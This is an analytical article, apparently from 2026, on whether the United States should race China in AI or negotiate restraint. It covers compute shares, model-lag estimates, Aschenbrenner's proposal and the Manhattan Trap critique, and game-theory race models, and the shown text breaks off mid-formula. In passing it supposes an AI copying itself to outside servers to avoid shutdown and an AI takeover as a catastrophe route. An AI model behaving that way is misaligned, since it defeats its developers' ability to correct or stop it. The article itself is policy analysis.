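# Racing to Dominate China in AI or Negotiating to Avoid an Arms Race

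## The two strategies and where the United States and China stand

American debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and China centres on two broad strategies. Under the dominance strategy, the United States invests heavily in AI and restricts its rivals' access to chips and know-how to gain a lead too large for China to contest. Under the negotiation strategy, it seeks an agreement with China to limit AI development instead of racing. Supporters of dominance argue that whoever builds the most powerful AI will set the terms for everyone else, and that this must not be an authoritarian state. Supporters of negotiation answer that if the United States races, China has a reason to race too, and that both governments will then neglect safety while developing a technology neither knows how to control.

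The argument is about a decade old. In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030, and American officials and commentators began to speak of an "AI arms race". Congress created a national commission on AI and security the following year. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an all-out American effort. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones. It shook stock markets around the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By December 2026 heads of leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown, President Trump had refused one, and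 Washington and Beijing had opened a dialogue.

### What the two sides fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. One such system could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might need only a week to design a weapon that would take a national laboratory twenty years. Many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

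Supporters of the dominance strategy see it as urgent because AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on every rival, including by force. An AI that could find every enemy submarine and disable every missile launcher at once would provide that advantage. Such a lead is hard to achieve. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb.

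Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers before engineers can shut it down. The engineers' nationality would make little difference to the consequences.

In the study of war, an arms race is a competition in which each side builds up because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If one country builds a missile shield, for instance, its neighbour may fear that its own missiles no longer deter anyone, and build more of them. This can happen even if neither country wants a war. Reassurance can ease a security dilemma, but it does little against a rival that wants supremacy whatever the other side does.

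### Positions in between

Few participants hold either strategy in its pure form. Some want to lead first and negotiate later because they think China will concede more to a rival it cannot catch. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigns for tighter chip controls, recommends extending the American lead. It also recommends a data centre that outsiders could fully inspect and federal research on verification, meaning how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Leading first could make negotiating later harder, since a country far ahead has less reason to bargain and the country behind may see any freeze as a way to keep it in second place.

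Others would slow down while staying ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. If American companies are seven months ahead of China, they can give up at most seven months before Chinese developers pass them. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible before companies slow down. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic has a commercial stake in these measures, since the Chinese models they target undercut its prices.

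The weak point is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is largely psychological and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any slowdown. That conclusion fits the policies on offer, none of which sets a threshold for starting to slow down.

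The remaining variants rely less on being ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Campaigners for a moratorium want both countries bound by an agreement to stop developing AI above some level of capability.

### Four questions in one word

People who talk of a "race" with China often treat four separate questions as one.

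Companies in the United States and China compete for customers, and both militaries want AI, but it is a stronger claim that the two countries are racing to reach superintelligence first. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China's 2017 plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative as programmes for using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools. A country can pursue that goal with models that are several months old.

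Whether anyone can win the AI race depends on how fast progress compounds. Suppose AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A six-month lead then makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Advocates of dominance generally expect something closer to the second case. In the first case, the race has no end, and the leader has to defend its lead year after year.

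Even the winner of the race might not be safe. It would still have to control the AI it had built, and racing would have left it less time to learn how. It would also have to get through the period just before victory, when a rival that expects to lose for good has the strongest motive to attack.

The United States and China could avoid an AI arms race if China would hold back when the United States did, and if each could check on the other. Someone may believe that a race is under way and that winning it would be dangerous, and still support racing because they think no agreement would hold. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is really about whether an agreement would hold.

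### Who has the chips, and who builds the models

The American lead is widest in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), using customs and production records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of each year's new compute was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which draws on Epoch's data. Epoch also estimates that Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

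China's share is even smaller when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neither count includes all the compute Chinese developers use, because they also rent chips in foreign data centres, above all in Malaysia. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter that favours tighter controls, estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the portion suited to training the most advanced models. Adding the rented fifth to the 10 percent on Chinese soil would bring China's share to 12 or 13 percent, roughly a sixth of the American share. Smuggling makes these figures less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent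 of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them, is American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's combined index of capabilities in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also compete at or near the top. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). They release many of their models as open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Epoch estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

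### How many months behind

Most estimates from 2026 place the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The usual method is to give a Chinese model a set of tests, find the earliest American model that did as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a model released in June 2026 on nine current benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a technique from exam scoring that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking alone, it matched a model from February 2026, a lag of four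 months. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable in hacking to American models four months older, based on 70 tasks with five attempts at each. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, finds shorter lags in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Evaluators keep revising their indexes, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, so Raschka uses one fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measures the time between the first closed model with an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the work, Moonshot's Kimi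 K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, its predecessor Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130, with most lags between two and six months.

Part of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the American model it had matched was 93 days old. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release shortens it, so measurements taken on release day show it at its lowest. Rankings change for the same reason. According to The Korea Times, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth in September, although the model itself had not got worse.

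The choice of tests matters more. Developers can tune a model to a published benchmark, or its questions can leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. GLM-5.2 fits that pattern. Z.ai advertised its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The model scored 75 percent on a public software test, compared with 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42 percent compared with 78 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

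Percentages on easy tests also mislead in another way. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence announced that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Seven weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on the current Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026). Raschka's figures, from an older version of the firm's tests, put the same two models at 368 and 337, or 8 percent apart. The newer index includes a measure of how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models do worse. None of these percentages can be converted into a lead in months.

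Some estimates also differ in which groups of models they compare. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its longer series shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but the data stop at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Every method that counts from public release misses models that companies on either side have not released.

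Estimates of how far China lags show no clear trend. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the gap was roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index at that time. GLM-5.2 then did better. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the lag might grow to nine months as Washington restricts rented chips and American companies guard against distillation.

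The growing American advantage in chips has done little to lengthen the country's lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training but is only some six and a half months ahead, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The same study suggests that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). If that is right, distillation from the answers that American models give their users halves the lead that the extra chips should provide, and controls on chips alone will not restore it.

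## The case for an overwhelming lead: Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project proposal

The best-known case for an overwhelming American lead is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team studying how people could control AI more capable than themselves. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress proposed a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb.

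Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in his forecast. When the essay came out, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Undated course notes from Aalborg University give the fund's size as more than $1.5 billion.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, through recursive self-improvement. The rest of his argument depends on this speed, because slower progress would give a rival time to catch up.

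In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. He compares it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition and Iraq had forces of similar size but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of AI scientists and engineers, working day and night, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological advantage.

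Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. Such a defence would have to be nearly perfect, because even three nuclear missiles could destroy three cities. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles, but that rate still lets about three through.

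Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building more than the United States and by stealing from it. Chinese factories could already make AI chips similar to Nvidia's A100 of 2020, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies' unpublished methods might be worth as much as a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought the companies' security was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal these methods. Spies could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, so China would not have to train an AGI itself. So far China has done better at copying than at outbuilding the United States, partly through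 distillation, which doesn't require spying.

Aschenbrenner also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. Dictators have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Robot soldiers and police could be perfectly obedient, and AI could monitor every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner says he wants democracies to win because he does not know which values are right, and democracies can correct their mistakes. As his critics argue, that is also a reason to oppose any permanent concentration of power, including an American one.

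Aschenbrenner also makes a less familiar argument about safety. He accepts that developers may lose control of superintelligence, and he thinks this is most likely in a close race. A country two months ahead could not stop to check its systems, because its rival would win. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months at the critical point or give much of its compute to safety research. He therefore wants the United States to speed up now so that it has time to slow down for safety work later.

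Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to cheat would have had the only bombs in the world. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be like an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons, since a secret programme that got a few months ahead might win outright.

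Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of new weapons. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would have no alternative. But he also writes, in a note to the same chapter, that countries about to fall behind for good will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres. The offer would thus reach Beijing just when it had most reason to attack. China would also have to trust American promises that nobody could enforce, because the United States would be able to impose its will on every other country.

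*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his dated forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to treat AI as a military secret, but it has loosened export controls and favoured commercial deals. This matters because his plan needs a government that protects the lead and then gives some of it up. The review also found that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models weakens his optimism about safety.

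### What a lead buys

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and both advance at the same speed. American developers reach a level of capability that worries them and stop for six months to work on safety, while China keeps going. When the Americans start again, they are still six months ahead and have done six months of safety work.

Suppose Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model two months into the six-month pause. China catches up immediately. If the Americans do not notice and complete the pause, they finish four months behind. If they notice, they will probably end the pause, and their safety researchers will have had two months instead of six.

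| American lead at the start | What happens during a six-month pause | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | No theft | 18 months ahead |
| 12 months | No theft | 6 months ahead |
| 2 months | No theft | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | China steals the weights after two months | 4 months behind |

Stealing model weights would not give China more chips. If a shortage of compute made China advance at half the American speed, the United States would end the pause two months behind instead of four. But Aschenbrenner warns that China might take fewer precautions and so move faster. In either case, one theft can cancel out a year of research, so a country that wants time for safety may gain more from protecting its models than from building them sooner.

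In 2026 the United States led by four to eight months, so a six-month pause would leave it somewhere between two months behind and two months ahead. The plan requires a larger lead, and it also requires that six months be enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. If that took five years of research, no lead anyone has proposed would be long enough.

### The Commission's recommendation

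The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year. In November 2024, its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended giving the government authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

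The Commission did not name a budget, and neither measure concerned the security of model weights. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a programme without that security might develop AGI for China as well as the United States. The goal was also unclear, because the commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive field, then added that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second, so Congress could not have told from this definition when the programme had succeeded.

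Most of the Commission's evidence showed the United States ahead. It found that American companies led in AI models, total compute and advanced chips, and cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. To show China's ambition, it pointed to the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014. This is good evidence that China wants a leading AI industry, but none of it concerns a programme to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

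Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a reason to race that did not depend on evidence of a Chinese programme. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks before, which made the warning easy to believe. The warning is a good reason to watch China closely, but as a reason to race it would apply just as well if China were doing nothing, because a lack of evidence could always mean that the surprise was still to come.

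The interviewer also asked about loss of control. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His answer leaves open whether a government that had AGI could control it.

### From the recommendation to the Action Plan

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their proposal to Congress and the new administration. The White House soon adopted the goal of dominance but left the work to private companies. In July it published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". In the preamble, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *What Trump's AI action plan means for US tech leadership*, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

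The plan mainly aimed to let industry move as fast as possible, according to Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025). The administration proposed removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, and enforcing chip restrictions more strictly. It also proposed research on how AI systems work and how to control them. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most of the proposals were near-term and within federal agencies' existing powers. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put some of them into effect.

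The plan described a different race from Aschenbrenner's. According to its introduction, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" wins, sets the world's standards, and gains economic and military benefits. The administration therefore encouraged American companies to release open-weight models for the rest of the world to build on. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the most capable models secret, which is hard for a country trying to sell its technology everywhere.

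On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order concerns AI for science and mentions neither AGI nor China. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, research data and AI models in one platform, list at least 20 scientific problems within 60 days, and try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The work depends on funding from Congress. The department described the aim as doubling the productivity of American science.

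When competing companies develop frontier AI, the leading company cannot use the country's lead over China to work on safety unless the others pause too. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, but its leading company is only two months ahead of the next American one. If the leading company pauses for six months, it falls four months behind a domestic competitor. Someone would have to coordinate the pause through a single government project, a law or an agreement among the companies. The Action Plan provided for none of these.

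### What the original project suggests

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German physicists had begun work on uranium in 1939, but by mid-1942 German authorities had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they limited the work to modest research on reactors. The Manhattan Project was just starting then, so it spent nearly all of its roughly $2 billion after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

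American investigators found this out in November 1944, from papers that German scientists had left in Strasbourg. The project continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned because the reason for the work had gone. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945. A defender of dominance can fairly reply that nobody in Washington could have known in 1942 what the Germans had decided, and that an unnecessary race was a smaller mistake than letting Hitler have the only bomb. But the example also shows how hard it is to stop a programme once it has money, staff and momentum, and Aschenbrenner's plan requires a pause just when the programme is most successful.

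Secrecy failed as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It did not save more because Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals model weights, by contrast, has the finished product and can run it on chips already in place.

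The four-year American monopoly on the bomb may have reassured Western Europe, and it let the United States send most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army. But the monopoly did not stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June. The United States had only about 50 bombs that year, and Stalin doubted that it would use them over Berlin. Defenders of dominance can answer that superintelligence would be far more useful than 50 bombs, since it could improve itself, build weapons and find ways to win without mass killing. If so, the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about whether a lead in superintelligence would turn out well or badly.

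In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet government wanted them destroyed first. It would not accept controls while its rival had the only bombs, and it kept working on its own. Aschenbrenner's offer follows the same order, with the United States winning before China accepts the rules.

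Aschenbrenner cites the later nuclear settlement as a success for American leadership, because other countries accepted limits on weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. But the United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the lasting agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and each rival could destroy the other.

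### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's main assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap*, the most direct reply to him. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. They argue that a country racing under those conditions would have to overcome three dangers in turn.

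The first risk is war. If China believes that American superintelligence will neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to strike before the system is built, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which China would lack this motive. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. Washington might hide the project, but it could hardly conceal the data centres, the power supply and the chip orders. Or China might expect to win the race itself, which would mean the close contest that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. Better security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can no longer keep up by spying.

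A country that avoids war still has to control the AI it has built. A modest improvement in AI would not let one country overwhelm all the others, so a decisive advantage implies a very fast jump in capability. Control methods that work on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and a fast jump leaves little time to find new ones. Losing control would also do more damage, because the AI would be able to defeat every army.

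Even a controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy at home. The few people in charge of it, whether company executives or security officials, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. They could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone today. A rushed, secret project would also give Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand. Katzke and Futerman think winning Aschenbrenner's race could end the system he wants to protect, in which nobody has unchecked power.

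They conclude that both countries would do better to hold back if each had good enough reason to believe the other was doing the same.

A defender of dominance can answer the argument about war by pointing out that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no bomb with which to retaliate. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be much riskier, since China would invite immediate retaliation in order to prevent a harm that might never come. The defender can add that Katzke and Futerman's three ways of avoiding war leave out reassurance, because China might prefer an American offer to a war if it expected to keep its government and share the benefits. The historical comparison is limited, though, because a Chinese bomb did not threaten to end American independence, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks American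 superintelligence could end China's.

A defender of an overwhelming lead can respond to worries about loss of control by saying that the danger comes from close races, and that a country far enough ahead can stop just short of the dangerous level. This answer is reasonable if developers can recognise that level before they pass it, and if nobody steals the model while they wait.

Concentrated power is a danger in any country that builds superintelligence. Defenders of an American lead can point out that the United States at least starts with elections, courts and a free press. That is a good reason to prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, but not to prefer it to none at all, so it supports seeking a lead only if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway.

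Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that thinks there is a 10 percent chance it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If the government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will race. Holding back would become the safer choice only if an agreement brought the estimated chance of a Chinese programme below 10 percent. They believe inspectors could achieve that, because a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too large to hide. Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too easy and too tempting.

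### Does racing serve the winner?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) asks whether racing benefits even the country most likely to win. It defines racing as making speed the main aim of AI policy. The paper lists five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI could take over, a small group could use it to seize power, or fear of it could start a war. A series of smaller shocks could bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back.

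Better methods for making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the risk of an AI takeover. A country could win the race with a perfectly obedient system and still suffer any of the other four. Preventing those takes laws, agreements between governments and public debate, which AI cannot speed up very much.

Racing also makes technical safety work harder. If it doubles the rate of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and such tests are of little use if competition keeps a company from holding back a model that fails.

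Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even winning the race would give a country control over its rivals. On a hypothetical scale, AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15, but perhaps not AI at level 29. Staying 15 levels ahead would be difficult, because rivals can steal or distil the leader's models, or sabotage its work. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are at level two or three, while keeping out the best-equipped governments takes level five. Recursive self-improvement might open up a large gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not have won anything.

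A defender can object that this describes a country that never slows down, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to race early and stop later. Suppose researchers would have four months at a normal pace to study the last generation of models before the dangerous one, and racing cuts that to two. If racing produces a 12-month lead, the country can stop for six months, which gives the researchers eight months in total. They have less time with earlier models but twice as much with the most important one. More capable models are also better subjects for safety research and can do some of the research themselves. But the whole benefit disappears if the country does not stop.

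Even if a decisive advantage is doubtful, a defender of racing can argue that a small chance of permanent Chinese domination justifies an expensive precaution. But a small chance of losing control of superintelligence also justifies precautions, and racing increases that chance. The case for racing must therefore compare the two risks, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. If leads are as hard to keep as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, coming second is also less dangerous than Aschenbrenner fears, because the country behind can catch up.

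Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely.

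## When racing is rational: a game model worked through

Whether a country should race depends partly on what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Its models leave out most of politics, but they show which assumptions lead to racing and which to restraint.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. An AI race with this structure might have the following payoffs. The American result comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

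| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China. Each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each country would do better to break it even if it were certain the other would keep it.

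The trust game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a country racing alone might lose control of what it builds, so racing against a restrained rival is worth less to it than mutual restraint.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

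Now each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed this kind of preference in January 2026. When asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

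In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat, while in a trust game each side only needs good reason to believe that the other is complying. Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty on the grounds that a few months of secret work could win everything, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust game because it endangers the winner as well.

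The simplest way to decide between them is to ask how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares a country that keeps to a mutual halt with one that breaks it and builds superintelligence alone. If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, breaking the halt is the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 50 percent. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and at 99 times it is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this calculation, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped.

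### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Teams cut safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra chance of disaster.

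The outcome depends on how hostile the teams are and how many compete. Suppose that capability varies over a range twice as wide as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', then under the paper's formulas two teams would have no reason to cut safety, but five teams would cut it until the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If those five teams were half as hostile, the chance would be 20 percent.

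Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent if each learns its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close behind.

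In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. A competitor that hates its rival enough therefore loses nothing by risking a disaster when the alternative is defeat. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would reject that assumption, and a more recent model drops it.

### A model with a cost for losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In the paper's model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and five quantities determine the result.

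| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between the leader and the laggard | 0 for equals, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage | 0 if losing safely is as good as winning, 1 if the winner takes all |
| C | Cost of losing control of superintelligence | Measured against a safe win, which is worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about the technology, which gives the weaker side a better chance | Above 0 |
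| s | Safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control | 1 for a country that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

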